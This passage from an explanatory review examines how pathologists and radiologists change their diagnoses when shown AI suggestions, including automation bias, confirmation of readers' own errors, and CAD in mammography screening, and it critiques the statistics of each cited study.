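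Assistance reduced the average error from about 14 percentage points to 12. To count harmful changes, the researchers used a threshold of 25% tumour cells, the minimum for one common method of DNA sequencing. An estimate was correct if it fell on the same side of the threshold as the true value. A change was harmful if the participant's unassisted estimate was correct but the AI's estimate and the participant's assisted estimate were both wrong.

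In 38 of the 560 assisted estimates, or 7%, a participant who had been right alone changed to a wrong answer after a wrong AI suggestion. The researchers call this 7% the automation bias rate. It is not the chance that a wrong suggestion misleads a pathologist, because the 560 also include estimates for which the AI was right or the participant had already been wrong alone. If the AI had been wrong on four of the 20 images, for example, participants would have seen 112 wrong suggestions, and the 38 reversals would be 34% of them.

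Rosbach and colleagues note that earlier medical studies found similar rates, between 6% and 11%. But a rate with this denominator rises with the AI's error rate, so the agreement may be a coincidence.

The AI also led participants to correct a wrong estimate in 29 cases. By this measure, participants who crossed the threshold to agree with the AI were wrong slightly more often than right, even though the average error fell. This can happen because the threshold ignores the size of a change. Moving from 26% to 24% can count as a harmful reversal, while moving from 70% to 40% isn't counted at all.

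#### How strongly the AI's number pulled the estimate

In a longer analysis of the same data, Rosbach, Ammeling and colleagues (2026), in *Stuck on Suggestions*, treated each assisted estimate as a weighted average of the participant's unaided estimate and the AI's prediction:

assisted estimate ≈ 0.55 × unaided estimate + 0.44 × AI prediction

Suppose a pathologist would say 20% alone and the AI predicts 60%. Without the model's constant term, the formula gives 0.55 × 20 + 0.44 × 60, or about 37%, close to the midpoint of 40%.

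A weight of 0.44 can be reasonable, because the average of two equally good, independent estimates is usually more accurate than either one. The problem is giving weight to a bad prediction. The AI's prediction had a weight of 0.30 when it was further from the truth than the participant's own estimate, and 0.74 when it was closer. Participants seem to have recognised many of the poor predictions without being able to ignore them.

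These weights probably overstate the AI's influence. If the participants had repeated the task without AI, their second estimates would again have been scattered around the true percentages. The AI's predictions were also related to the true percentages, so the formula would have given them some weight even though nobody had seen them. A group that repeated the task unaided would have shown how much weight, but the experiment didn't have one. The same problem affects the 38 harmful reversals, because some participants would have crossed the threshold on a second attempt anyway.

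#### Time pressure and experience

Participants judged half the images in each session with a ten-second countdown. The researchers chose this length because the fastest person in a pilot test averaged ten seconds per image. The image blurred after three-quarters of the time, but participants could still submit an estimate after the countdown ended.

The weight given to the AI's prediction was 0.41 without the countdown and 0.48 with it. This fits the idea that people rely more on advice when they have no time to check it. But hurried unaided estimates are also less reliable, and that alone would shift some weight from them to the AI's prediction.

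Harmful reversals were equally common with and without the countdown, occurring in 19 of 280 estimates in each condition. The researchers concluded that time pressure made these reversals more severe, because their average error was 27.8 points with the countdown and 19.4 without it. With only 19 cases in each group and errors that varied widely, this difference could easily be due to chance.

Time pressure may also make AI more useful. The AI reduced the average error by about 3 points with the countdown and 2 without it, though this difference was not significant either. Pathologists at work are usually short of time because of their caseload rather than a countdown on each case, so they may react differently from the participants.

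More experienced participants relied on the AI less. The researchers scored reliance from 0 (the participant's estimate didn't change) to 1 (the participant adopted the AI's number) and sorted participants into four bands of experience. Reliance fell by 0.06 with each band, so someone with more than 15 years' experience would score about 0.18 lower than someone with less than five, though only two participants were in the lowest band. Relying less on the AI also means ignoring good predictions, so lower reliance doesn't necessarily mean better judgement.

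Participants who were more confident without AI also relied on it slightly less, while those who were more confident with AI relied on it more. The second result may simply mean that people feel surer of an answer when the AI agrees with it.

#### When the AI repeats the reader's own mistake

An AI can also do harm by agreeing with someone who is already wrong. Rosbach, Kießig and colleagues (2024), in *When Two Wrongs Don't Make a Right*, looked for this in the same experiment. They selected 78 cases in which the participant's unaided estimate and the AI's prediction were both more than 5 points from the truth, in the same direction, and within 15 points of each other. They compared these with 139 cases in which the participant's unaided estimate was also wrong but the AI's prediction was more than 15 points from it.

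The AI's weight was 0.60 when it confirmed the participant's error and 0.43 when it disagreed. The researchers interpret this as confirmation bias, the tendency to favour information that supports what one already believes. The evidence for that is weak, because the two weights are uncertain enough that their difference could be due to chance. It is also hard to tell whether the final estimate followed the participant's first estimate or the AI's prediction when the two are close together.

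The analysis also included only cases in which the assisted estimate was still wrong, so it can't show how often an AI that repeats someone's mistake stops them from correcting it.

On a five-point scale, participants' average confidence in their wrong answers was 3.87 when the AI had confirmed the error and 3.24 when it had disagreed. Confirming an error doesn't reduce accuracy, because the person was already wrong. But a pathologist who feels surer of a wrong diagnosis may be less likely to order another test or ask a colleague.

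The researchers expected time pressure to strengthen confirmation bias but concluded that it weakened the bias. They measured the bias by how closely the distance between a participant's final answer and the AI's tracked the distance between their initial answer and the AI's. This link would also weaken if hurried participants gave the AI more weight in every case, as the other analysis suggests they did.

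### Carcinomas missed in throat biopsies

Bellahsen-Harrar, Lubrano and colleagues (2025), in *Exploring the risks of over-reliance on AI in diagnostic pathology*, tested eight pathologists from different French hospitals on 115 biopsies of the larynx. The pathologists classified each biopsy as no precancerous change, low-grade dysplasia, high-grade dysplasia (a more serious precancerous change) or invasive carcinoma. They read every slide with and without AI, in random order and at least two weeks apart.

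Overall, AI assistance raised the eight pathologists' sensitivity for carcinoma from 82.7% to 88.8%. Each assessed 39 carcinomas, so together they missed the carcinoma in 35 of 312 readings with the AI and about 54 without it.

The AI missed six of the 39 carcinomas. In 48 readings of these six with the AI's help, the pathologists missed the carcinoma 19 times. In five of those 19 readings, the same pathologist had recognised the carcinoma without AI, and in the other 14 they had missed it without AI too.

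The five new misses lowered sensitivity on the six carcinomas by at most about 10 percentage points. It fell from 34 of 48 (71%) to 29 of 48 (60%) if no pathologist found one of these carcinomas only with the AI, and by less otherwise. On the 33 carcinomas that the AI recognised, the pathologists made up to 24 more correct diagnoses with it than without it, far more than the five new misses.

The AI had also labelled three cases of high-grade dysplasia as carcinoma, two of them with high confidence. The pathologists corrected all three. As in the British mammography experiment, they handled false alarms better than missed cancers, although three slides are too few to be sure.

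#### The confidence score

The AI displayed a confidence score, labelled high or low, with each suggested category. The score is the gap between the probabilities the AI gives its two most likely categories. For example, confidence is high if the AI gives carcinoma a probability of 90% and high-grade dysplasia 7%, a gap of 83 points, but low if it gives them 44% and 48%, a gap of 4 points.

All six missed carcinomas had low scores, so the pathologists had a warning each time. According to Bellahsen-Harrar and colleagues, the less experienced ones ignored it. A recently qualified pathologist and a community pathologist who did not specialise in head and neck disease both accepted suggestions of low-grade dysplasia or no precancerous change, errors that could seriously delay treatment. Two head and neck specialists made less serious errors, diagnosing carcinomas as high-grade dysplasia. One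 accepted this diagnosis from the AI, and the other chose it over the AI's suggestion of low-grade dysplasia.

This pattern is plausible, but it comes from a handful of readings by four people. The researchers also inferred from the pathologists' answers that they had ignored the score, but someone can notice a warning and still find the suggestion convincing. All the pathologists had received a written guide and a video tutorial, but the researchers concluded that this was not enough training for the less experienced ones.

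The six slides were also difficult to read. Some had been cut at an angle or had crushed tissue, and one had carcinoma beneath a normal surface. A pathologist may therefore learn from a low score that a slide is difficult without getting any help in diagnosing it.

### A lung pathology trial with few wrong suggestions

The largest of the four experiments shows most clearly why a pathologist can follow a wrong suggestion without being harmed by it. In *A Clinically Validated Foundation Model for Comprehensive Lung Pathology Interpretation* (Guo, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), eight pathologists diagnosed 658 cases with and without AI, giving 5,264 pairs of readings. Their accuracy rose from 83.2% without AI to 91.7% with it.

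The AI was wrong in 120 of the assisted readings (2.3%). In 93 of these 120 (77.5%), the pathologist's final answer matched the AI's wrong prediction. But in 81 of those 93, the same pathologist had also been wrong without AI, so only 12 were new errors.

Across all 120 readings, the pathologists were right 34 times without AI and 26 times with it, a drop of about 7 percentage points. With AI, 12 of their right answers became wrong, while 4 wrong answers became right despite the AI's wrong prediction. The gap between how often they followed the wrong predictions and how much accuracy they lost varied across the four tasks.

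| Task | Readings with a wrong prediction | Final answer matched it | Right unaided | Right assisted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Primary or metastatic tumour (biopsy) | 24 | 11 | 16 | 13 |
| Benign or malignant (frozen section) | 16 | 12 | 3 | 4 |
| Type of lung cancer | 24 | 22 | 6 | 2 |
| Where a tumour started | 56 | 48 | 9 | 7 |
| All | 120 | 93 | 34 | 26 |

On frozen sections, which are slides prepared quickly during an operation, the pathologists matched 12 of 16 wrong predictions but gave one more right answer with the AI than without it. On biopsies, they matched fewer than half of the wrong predictions but gave three fewer right answers with the AI. Ranking the two tasks only by how often the pathologists matched wrong predictions would therefore suggest, incorrectly, that the AI harmed accuracy more on frozen sections.

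Guo and colleagues emphasise that the 12 new errors make up 0.2% of all assisted readings, a share that is small mainly because the AI was so rarely wrong. The errors make up 10% of the readings in which the AI was wrong, and 35% of the 34 such readings that the pathologist had got right without AI, the only ones in which a new error was possible. The 35% figure best describes how easily the pathologists were misled, but the 0.2% figure is closer to the risk for an average patient.

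Right predictions persuaded pathologists more often than wrong ones did. When a pathologist had been wrong alone and the AI was right, the pathologist's assisted answer was right in 473 of 797 readings (59%). Across all readings, right predictions raised accuracy by 8.8 percentage points. The AI would therefore have to be wrong about 57% of the time for the harm from its wrong predictions to cancel the benefit of its right ones, which is far above its actual error rate.

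The 81 repeated errors can be harmful even though they aren't new, because a correct prediction might have fixed many of them. They also resemble the cases in which Rosbach and colleagues found that people became more confident in a mistake.

#### The trial's design and its developers

The trial's design was sound in several respects. The researchers registered it publicly, randomly chose which pathologists would start with AI, and left four weeks between sessions. The benefit was about the same when they analysed only the first session, before anyone had seen a case twice. Because they randomised the order of reading rather than the care of patients, the trial measures diagnostic accuracy and can't show whether patients did better.

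The people who developed the AI also ran the trial and analysed the results. All eight pathologists came from Nanfang Hospital in Guangzhou, which also supplied data for developing the AI and employs several of the paper's authors. The results may still be right, but independent researchers have more reason to look for cases in which a system does harm.

The AI may also make more errors at other hospitals. In a separate test on surgical specimens, its AUC for telling primary from metastatic tumours was about 0.09 and 0.12 lower at two outside hospitals than at the hospital where the developers had trained it. A higher error rate could change both the number of new errors and how much the pathologists trust the AI.

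The 120 readings with wrong predictions also covered only 15 cases, two of them frozen sections, because all eight pathologists saw the same prediction for each case. A different 15 cases could easily give a different loss of accuracy, so the evidence is much weaker than it would be from 120 separate cases.

All 15 were among the third of cases in which the AI was least confident, but the pathologists saw its predictions without confidence scores. It is uncertain whether seeing a low score would have helped them, given what happened with the throat biopsies.

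### Why the losses differ

The three experiments on diagnosis can be compared directly on just the readings in which the AI was wrong. The liver cancer figures are estimates, and the larynx figures cover only the carcinomas that the AI missed.

| Task | AI error rate | Right unaided | Right assisted | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Liver cancers | 16% | 81–84% | 57% | About 25 points |
| Laryngeal carcinomas | 15% | Up to 71% | 60% | Up to 10 points |
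| Lung pathology | 2.3% | 28% | 22% | 7 points |

Much of the difference between liver and lung comes from how well the pathologists did without AI. The liver pathologists would have got most of their slides right alone, so wrong suggestions could turn more of their answers wrong than those of the lung pathologists, who got nearly three-quarters of their slides wrong even without AI. As a share of the right answers pathologists would have given alone, the net loss was about 30% for liver cancers and 24% for lung pathology, a much smaller gap than in percentage points. For laryngeal carcinomas, the loss was at most 15% of those answers.

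An AI that makes fewer errors is not necessarily safer when it is wrong, because its remaining errors may not be limited to very hard cases. The lung trial is consistent with errors only on such cases, but in the British mammography experiment the AI missed many cancers that readers had found unaided.

The experiments also differed in when the AI's answer appeared. The liver pathologists had to look at the slide and choose a patch before they saw it, so they could form their own view first. In the other three, the AI's output was available during the assisted reading. The liver pathologists still lost the most accuracy, so looking at the slide first was not enough to prevent a loss. The tasks differ too much to show whether it helped.

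None of the four experiments had pathologists record an answer, see the AI's suggestion and then decide whether to revise their answer. When the papers say the AI "overturned" a correct judgement, they are comparing two answers given weeks apart. Even without AI, pathologists sometimes give a different answer to the same slide after that long. In the lung trial, 20 answers went from right to wrong even though the AI's prediction was right. A second unaided reading of the same slides would show how many of the new errors would have happened without AI.

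## Reader studies with AI at its ordinary error rate

In many of the experiments described so far, researchers invented the AI's errors or chose cases that it got wrong. Most reader studies instead compare readers' overall accuracy with and without the AI, at whatever error rate it has on the study's cases. Even when overall accuracy improves, it can fall substantially on some cases or for some readers.

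### What these studies usually find

*Diagnostic accuracy of artificial intelligence-assisted radiology assessment of cancer*, a 2025 review by Zhao, Packer and colleagues, covers 34 studies in which readers looked for cancer on chest X-rays, CT or MRI. In the 23 studies with enough data to pool, readers' sensitivity was about 67% without AI and 79% with it, and their specificity was 82% without AI and 87% with it.

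The reviewers nevertheless describe the overall difference as not statistically significant. The studies covered very different cancers and readers, which made the pooled figures imprecise. The reviewers also had to pool assisted and unaided results separately, because only two studies gave a confidence interval for the difference between them. Comparing the two conditions within each study could have detected a smaller effect.

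There was some concern about bias in half the studies, mainly because many had readers look at the images first without AI and then with it. Seeing the images again probably doesn't explain most of the improvement, because sensitivity still rose by 13 points with AI when the reviewers left out seven studies that had no washout interval or did not make the reading order clear.

The choice of cases may matter more. The typical study had five or six readers and about 160 images, and on average about half the patients had cancer. One study used 52 oesophageal cancers that all the hospital's radiologists had originally missed, along with 48 normal scans. Because these cancers had already been missed, AI had much more room to improve readers' accuracy on them than to reduce it.

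*Deep Learning Algorithms Versus Radiologists in Digital Breast Tomosynthesis*, a meta-analysis of studies that used a three-dimensional form of mammography, found no significant improvement with AI assistance, either for radiologists as a whole or for junior and senior radiologists separately.

### A gain in mammography

For the recent eye-tracking study *Influence of AI Decision Support on Radiologists' Performance and Visual Search*, Jessie Gommers and colleagues asked 12 breast screening radiologists to read 150 mammography examinations, 75 of them with cancer. The AI marked suspicious regions and scored each from 1 to 100. The radiologists' average AUC rose from 0.93 unaided to 0.97 with AI, a statistically significant improvement.

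The effect on recall decisions is less certain than the improvement in how well radiologists ranked cases by suspicion. Radiologists recalled women with cancer in 735 of 900 unaided readings and 785 of 900 assisted readings, so sensitivity rose from 81.7% to 87.2% (p = 0.06). Specificity rose from 89.0% to 91.1% (p = 0.46).

The 50 additional correct recalls are also a net figure. Suppose the AI had missed eight of the 75 cancers, and radiologists' sensitivity on those eight had fallen by 32 points, as it did on the missed cancers in the experiment by Taib and colleagues. The radiologists would have lost about 31 correct recalls. If they had gained 81 on the other 67 cancers, a rise of about 10 points, overall sensitivity would still have risen from 81.7% to 87.2%. This example is invented, but it shows that overall sensitivity can rise despite a loss as large as any in the earlier mammography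 experiments.

In RSNA's *AI Helps Radiologists Spot More Lesions in Mammograms* (2025), Gommers acknowledges that relying too much on wrong suggestions could cause missed cancers or unnecessary recalls. She considers the risk relatively low because AI can read mammograms as well as radiologists do. That accuracy is a reason to expect few errors, but it doesn't show that radiologists will catch them. Gommers also thinks low AI scores reassured radiologists and helped them move quickly through normal cases. The same reassurance would be harmful if the AI gave a low score to a woman with cancer.

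### No gain on chest X-rays

A 2026 study in Munich was closer to ordinary work because it used consecutive patients rather than an enriched test set. Lemke and colleagues had five radiologists with one to six years' experience read the chest X-rays of 1,200 patients, according to EMJ's *AI Speeds Chest X-Ray Reading Without Improving Accuracy*. Each radiologist read every case five times, once unaided and once with each of four commercial AI systems, with 14 days between sessions.

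Four of the five radiologists felt more confident with AI, but none of the systems consistently improved accuracy. For fluid around the lungs and lung nodules, several combinations of radiologist and AI system were less accurate than the same radiologist alone, because false positives increased. Three radiologists read significantly faster with AI, by 6 to 17 seconds per case.

The losses are uncertain for two reasons. First, five radiologists, four systems and five types of finding make 100 possible comparisons. Unless the researchers adjusted for this, about five would be significant by chance at the usual 5% threshold. Second, the reference diagnosis came from the final clinical report, with CT results where available. If the report missed a real nodule and the patient had no CT scan, a radiologist who found it with the AI's help would be marked wrong.

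The group found something similar for X-rays of bones and joints. Prucker, Lemke and colleagues report in *Real-world clinical impact of three commercial AI algorithms on musculoskeletal radiography interpretation* that two readers were faster and more confident with AI but about as accurate as without it. But EMJ's *AI Tools Can Improve Accuracy in Chest Radiograph Reporting* describes a 2026 study in which accuracy on bedside chest X-rays rose when AI filled in a structured report in advance.

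### How much the AI's accuracy matters

A 2023 experiment at Seoul National University compared a better and a worse AI on the same task. RSNA's *High Accuracy AI Improves Lung Cancer Detection* (2023) reports that 20 thoracic radiologists and 10 residents first read 120 chest X-rays, half from patients with lung cancer, without AI. Jong Hyuk Lee and colleagues then divided the readers into two groups that had performed equally well. Both groups read the X-rays again, one with an AI trained on a full dataset and the other with an AI trained on a tenth of it. The readers did not know there were two systems.

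The published accuracy figures and their confidence intervals imply that the better AI was wrong on about 14 of the 120 X-rays (12%) and the worse one on about 28 (23%).

| | Better AI | Worse AI |
|---|---|---|
| AI error rate | About 12% | About 23% |
| Readers' AUC, unaided | 0.77 | 0.75 |
| Readers' AUC, assisted | 0.82 | 0.75 |

Readers with the better AI also detected more of the cancers (63% against 53%), and their specificity rose from 88% to 94%. Readers with the worse AI did not improve on any of these measures, but their AUC did not fall either. An error rate of about 23% therefore seems to have been close to the point where the AI neither helped nor harmed readers.

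Both groups read the X-rays first without AI and then again with it. This order affects the comparison between the groups much less than it would affect a study with one group, because practice should have helped both about equally. The difference between them is therefore good evidence that the AI's accuracy mattered.

Readers' AUC did not change with the worse AI, but they still changed their reading to match it in 59% of the cases where the researchers measured this, compared with 67% in the group with the better AI. One thoracic radiologist with 17 years' experience correctly marked a 3-centimetre cancer when reading unaided, then changed the answer to normal after the worse AI classified the X-ray as normal. In the group with the better AI, a radiologist with 16 years' experience missed a 6.8-centimetre cancer at first and found it after the AI marked it.

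Chang Min Park, who led the study, concluded that AI helps only when it performs at least as well as the reader. Performing that well may be necessary, but a much larger experiment with chest X-rays, discussed later, shows that it isn't enough.

### Helped and hindered readers in the British CAD trial

The average can also hide differences between readers. The British CAD trial from 2004 found no significant average effect. Its 50 readers (30 radiologists, 15 radiographers and 5 breast clinicians) read the 180 cases with and without the software in random order. The original researchers found no evidence that the software affected more and less able readers differently. In *How to Discriminate between Computer-Aided and Computer-Hindered Decisions*, Povyakalo, Alberdi and colleagues (2013) reanalysed the results for the 60 cancers and concluded that it did.

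#### The method

They first scored each cancer's difficulty as the share of the 50 readers who missed it when unaided. Eighteen cancers scored 0 because every reader found them, and the average score was 0.24.

They then scored each reader's ability to discriminate between women with and without cancer:

ability = unaided sensitivity + unaided specificity − 1

A reader who recalls women at random scores 0, and a perfect reader scores 1. The average score in this trial was 0.57, which a reader with a sensitivity of 80% and a specificity of 77% would get.

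In the third step, the researchers estimated how likely a reader of a given ability was to recall a cancer of a given difficulty. They used logistic regression, a standard method for predicting yes-or-no outcomes, and fitted one model to the unaided readings and another to the assisted ones. Each model started with a constant, and a computer procedure then added or removed terms for difficulty, ability and their combinations. It kept a term only if the term improved the fit by more than a fixed penalty, which discourages models complicated enough to fit random variation.

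Subtracting one prediction from the other gave the estimated effect of the software:

effect = assisted chance of recall − unaided chance of recall

For a reader with an ability of 0.51 and a cancer with a difficulty of 0.28, the chance of recall rose from 66% to 75%. For the most able reader and a cancer that half the readers had missed, it fell from 74% to 51%.

The researchers plotted these effects and used the plot to choose cutoffs. They classed readers with an ability of at least 0.65 as "highly discriminating" and cancers that at least half the readers had missed as difficult. They then used the original readings to compare sensitivity with and without the software.

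| Readers | Cancers | Unaided sensitivity | Change with CAD |
|---|---|---|---|
| 44 less discriminating | 45 easier | 89.8% | +1.6 points |
| 44 less discriminating | 15 difficult | 29.3% | Not reported |
| 6 highly discriminating | 45 easier | 92.2% | Not reported |
| 6 highly discriminating | 15 difficult | 40.4% | −14.5 points |

The gain of 0.016, or 1.6 percentage points, had a 95% confidence interval of 0.3 to 2.8 points. The loss of 0.145, or 14.5 points, had an interval of 3.4 to 25.7 points. The gain amounts to about 32 more cancers found in nearly 2,000 readings, and the loss to about 13 fewer in 89. An average over all readers and cancers gives little weight to those 89 readings.

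#### How far to trust the result

Povyakalo and colleagues call their analysis exploratory. They chose the dividing lines between groups after seeing where the software appeared to help and harm, which tends to exaggerate the difference between groups. The confidence intervals do not account for that choice. The 14.5-point effect is therefore unconfirmed, but it is a reason to look for the same pattern in new data.

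Regression to the mean is another problem. The researchers chose the six best readers by their unaided results, then used those same results as the baseline for measuring the loss. Unusually high scores reflect luck as well as skill, so these readers would probably have done somewhat worse in any second set of readings, even without the software.

The table allows a rough estimate of how large this effect could be. All 50 readers together found about 31% of the difficult cancers unaided. In the extreme case, where the six were no better than everyone else and had only been lucky, their sensitivity would fall on average from 40% to about 31%. That would account for about 10 points of the 14.5-point drop. Real differences in skill would make the expected fall smaller. By the same calculation, chance explains at most about 0.3 points of the other group's gain.

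Povyakalo and colleagues thought that regression to the mean had little influence, because readers' ability was not significantly correlated with their unaided sensitivity (p = 0.08). This is only weak evidence against regression to the mean, since the six readers did have higher unaided sensitivity on the difficult cancers, where the loss appeared.

It is also uncertain whether wrong suggestions caused the loss. The software had correctly marked only 4 of the 15 difficult cancers, compared with 37 of the 45 easier ones, so missing marks are a plausible cause, and one that fits the 2004 experiment by Alberdi and colleagues. But when the researchers separated these cancers by whether the software had marked them correctly, they found no significant change in either group. The largest loss their model predicted, 43 points, was for a correctly marked cancer.

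### Which radiologists benefit?

*Heterogeneity and predictors of the effects of AI assistance on radiologists* (Yu, Moehring and colleagues, 2024) used a method that avoids regression to the mean. The researchers analysed how 140 radiologists judged chest X-rays with and without an AI that gave a probability for each of 15 findings. The radiologists also gave probabilities, and the researchers measured, on a scale from 0 to 100, how far these were from the average judgement of a panel of experts.

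The effect of AI varied from reader to reader. The change in a radiologist's average error with AI ranged from a fall of 1.4 points to a rise of 1.3. Errors without AI ranged from about 6 to 14 points. Some of the variation in AI's effect is due to chance, so the researchers used a statistical method that pulls extreme results towards the average. After this adjustment, average error fell by 0.47 points in the half of radiologists who benefited more and rose by 0.36 in the other half.

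Yu and colleagues tested whether weaker radiologists benefited more from AI. They measured unaided skill on one set of cases and the effect of AI on another, so that luck on the first set would not affect the second measurement. Unaided skill did not significantly predict the effect of AI. When the researchers used the same cases for both measurements, each additional point of unaided error was associated with about 0.3 points of extra benefit. This relationship was highly significant but largely an artefact, because radiologists who did badly by chance without AI would also seem to benefit more from it.

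This result is a strong reason to repeat the British analysis, using one set of cases to rank readers and another to measure the effect. Yu and colleagues did not test whether the best readers lose accuracy specifically on difficult cancers, so their result does not refute the British finding.

Years of experience, specialisation in chest radiology and previous use of AI tools did not predict who benefited either. In Zhao and colleagues' review, by contrast, readers with less than five years' experience gained 15 points of sensitivity and those with at least ten years gained 8. Regression to the mean can't explain that difference, since the reviewers grouped readers by years of experience rather than by score. But the groups came from different mixtures of studies, and many studies had only one reader in a group.

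Experience may also matter more with some kinds of AI assistance than with others. AuntMinnie's *Model confidence, reader expertise affect reader-LLM collaboration* describes an experiment in which ten readers assessed 100 chest imaging cases with explanations from a language model. The researchers suggest that expertise can protect readers from persuasive but wrong explanations.

#### The size and direction of the AI's error

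The AI's own error was a better predictor of its effect than anything Yu and colleagues knew about the radiologists.

| Distance between the AI's probability and the experts' | Change in radiologists' accuracy |
|---|---|
| Under 20 points | 0.7 points better |
| 20 to 40 points | 1.5 points worse |
| 40 to 60 points | 3.6 points worse |
| 60 to 80 points | 6.6 points worse |
| Over 80 points | 16.8 points worse |

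These figures are differences between assisted and unaided reading. One error of more than 80 points offset the benefit of about 25 good predictions. But the first row covers 176,130 judgements and the last only 371, so the worst errors had little effect on the average. The pattern did not hold for every finding, and it was reversed for pneumonia and consolidation (lung tissue filled with fluid or other material).

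AI probabilities that were too high did more harm than those that were too low. Radiologists even became more accurate when the AI's probability was up to 60 points too low. This seems to contradict the British mammography experiment, in which AI false negatives did the damage, but the two studies used different measures. If a radiologist working alone overestimates a probability, an AI that underestimates it can bring the final estimate closer to the truth. Yu and colleagues warn against using their result to infer how radiologists think, because several of the quantities are related.

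### Why an accurate AI may not help

The data came from an experiment by Agarwal, Moehring and colleagues (2026), reported in *Combining Human Expertise with Artificial Intelligence*, which was first released in 2023. The latest version covers 227 radiologists and focuses on two broad findings, cloudy areas in the lungs and abnormalities of the heart and central chest. The AI had an AUC of 0.85 and was more accurate than 78% of the radiologists. The radiologists saw 50 examples of the AI's output before starting.

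Most of the radiologists could have improved by copying the AI, but assistance did not improve their average accuracy, even though it moved their probability estimates about 18% closer to the AI's. Assistance helped in some cases and hurt in others. Radiologists did better when the AI gave a finding a very low probability, and worse when it gave one in the middle of the range. Assistance also helped radiologists who were uncertain and hurt those who had been confident, and usually right, that the finding was absent.

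About 48% of the radiologists improved with AI. That figure alone is weak evidence that AI affected them differently, because roughly half would appear to improve by chance if it had no effect on anyone. The adjusted estimates from Yu and colleagues are better evidence.

#### Two mistakes in combining evidence

Agarwal and colleagues explain the result with a model of how radiologists combine their own view with the AI's. The model uses log-odds, the logarithm of the odds that a finding is present, because independent pieces of evidence can simply be added on this scale. The version that fitted best was:

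assisted log-odds ≈ 0.88 × own log-odds + 0.26 × AI evidence

The AI evidence is how much the AI's output would shift the estimate of someone who knew only how common the finding was. If this evidence were independent of the radiologist's own, both should have a weight of 1. A weight of 0.26 means that radiologists relied far too little on the AI, the opposite of automation bias.

Giving the AI too little weight would reduce its benefit but could not by itself make decisions worse, because the radiologist would still move in the right direction. The harm comes from a second mistake, the double counting described earlier. Radiologists treat the AI's output as entirely new evidence, even though it is based on the same X-ray they are reading.

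Suppose a radiologist puts the probability of a finding at 10%, and the AI puts it at 40%. If 10% of patients have the finding, the AI's output multiplies the odds by six. A weight of 0.26 reduces that factor to about 1.6. Together with the slight discount on the radiologist's view, this raises the estimate from 10% to about 19%. But if the AI's output is based on a shadow that the radiologist has already examined and judged harmless, it adds no information, and the estimate should stay at 10%.

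This example matches the experiment's results. When the AI gave a probability between 20% and 60%, radiologists' estimates rose on average, whereas the model of an ideal reader predicted a fall. A model with underweighting alone made the same wrong prediction.

Agarwal and colleagues did not register this modelling in advance, and the right answers came from five chest specialists, not from biopsies or other definitive tests. The study's main results were similar when the right answer was defined in other ways. The AI showed only probabilities and did not mark the image. A mark might help a radiologist recognise that the AI's probability is based on something they have already considered.

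Knowing one's own accuracy better may also help. Agarwal and colleagues cite a 2026 study by Martin in which people who judged their own accuracy more realistically gained more from AI. In Agarwal and colleagues' data, the best policy would usually be to give a case either to the AI or to a radiologist working without it, unless radiologists learn to combine the evidence better.

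## Evidence from screening programmes and clinical trials

Screening programmes show how assisted reading works when patients depend on the results, cancer is rare, and readers use the same AI for months or years. Experiments can't reproduce these conditions well, especially the rarity of AI errors. *Nationwide real-world implementation of AI for cancer detection in population-based mammography screening* reports on PRAIM, a German study in which an AI system tagged 262,055 mammography examinations as normal. Radiologists found cancer in 45 of them, or about one in 5,800. Two radiologists read each examination and 119 took part, so the average radiologist read fewer than one of these 45 examinations in almost 20 months. By contrast, 14 of the 60 cases in the experiment by Taib and colleagues were cancers that the AI had missed.

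Screening programmes also have difficulty detecting a loss of accuracy on wrong suggestions, because they normally have either an assisted or an unaided reading of each case, not both. If a radiologist misses a cancer that the AI did not mark, nobody knows whether the same radiologist would have found it without AI. The cancer may also remain unknown until it causes symptoms. Researchers may have to wait two years to count cancers diagnosed between screening rounds, called interval cancers. Most programme studies therefore compare groups of women and report results for all cases together, whether the AI was right or wrong.

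### Computer-aided detection in the United States

American clinics widely adopted CAD, the older software that marks suspicious areas, before anyone knew how it affected ordinary screening. By 2008, radiologists were using it for 74% of screening mammograms in Medicare, the public insurance programme for older people.

AuntMinnie's *NEJM study pans CAD, draws attention and criticism* describes Joshua Fenton and colleagues' 2007 study of more than 222,000 women screened at 43 facilities in three states between 1998 and 2002. Seven of the facilities started using computer-aided detection (CAD) during the study. *Diagnostic Accuracy of Digital Screening Mammography With and Without Computer-Aided Detection* (Lehman, Wellman and colleagues, 2015) compared 495,818 digital mammograms read with CAD and 129,807 read without it. The mammograms came from 323,973 women screened at 66 facilities between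 2003 and 2009.

| | Fenton: before CAD | Fenton: after CAD | Lehman: without CAD | Lehman: with CAD |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sensitivity | 80.4% | 84.0% | 87.3% | 85.3% |
| Specificity | 90.2% | 87.2% | 91.4% | 91.6% |
| Cancers found per 1,000 examinations | 4.15 | 4.20 | 4.1 | 4.1 |

The Fenton columns cover only the seven facilities that adopted CAD. Their radiologists recalled about 30 more healthy women per 1,000 after adopting it, and the biopsy rate rose by 20%. The increase in sensitivity was not statistically significant, but only 156 women in the CAD period had cancer, too few to detect a modest change.

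The extra recalls fit the laboratory finding that false marks cause false alarms, but the researchers did not know which recalls followed a mark, and something else may have changed at the seven facilities. These facilities had recalled fewer women than others before adopting CAD, so some of the rise could have been a drift towards the average, although they ended up above it. Unfamiliarity with the software is a less likely explanation, because excluding the first three months of use gave similar results.

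Lehman and colleagues found no drop in specificity, but among 107 radiologists who read some mammograms with CAD and some without, sensitivity was 89.6% without CAD and 83.3% with it. The odds ratio was 0.53 (95% confidence interval 0.29 to 0.97). Starting from 89.6%, that interval corresponds to a fall of between less than 1 percentage point and about 18.

This comparison controls for differences between radiologists, but not fully for differences between patients. The radiologists worked with CAD at some sites and without it at others, and they may have used it more for difficult cases. In the study as a whole, 73% of the women whose mammograms were read with CAD had been screened about a year earlier, compared with 58% of the other women. Frequent screening tends to lower measured sensitivity because earlier rounds have already caught the more obvious cancers. Lehman and colleagues adjusted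 for this and still advise caution because the result comes from a subgroup.

Lehman and colleagues also suggest that radiologists may overlook cancers that CAD fails to mark, as in the experiment by Taplin and colleagues. This could explain the size of the fall in sensitivity. If CAD left 40% of cancers unmarked, as in that experiment, and had no effect on the others, a loss of about 16 points on the unmarked ones would lower overall sensitivity by 6 points. The two older experiments found losses of 7 and 18 points. But Lehman and colleagues could not test this explanation because they had no record of which cancers the software had marked.

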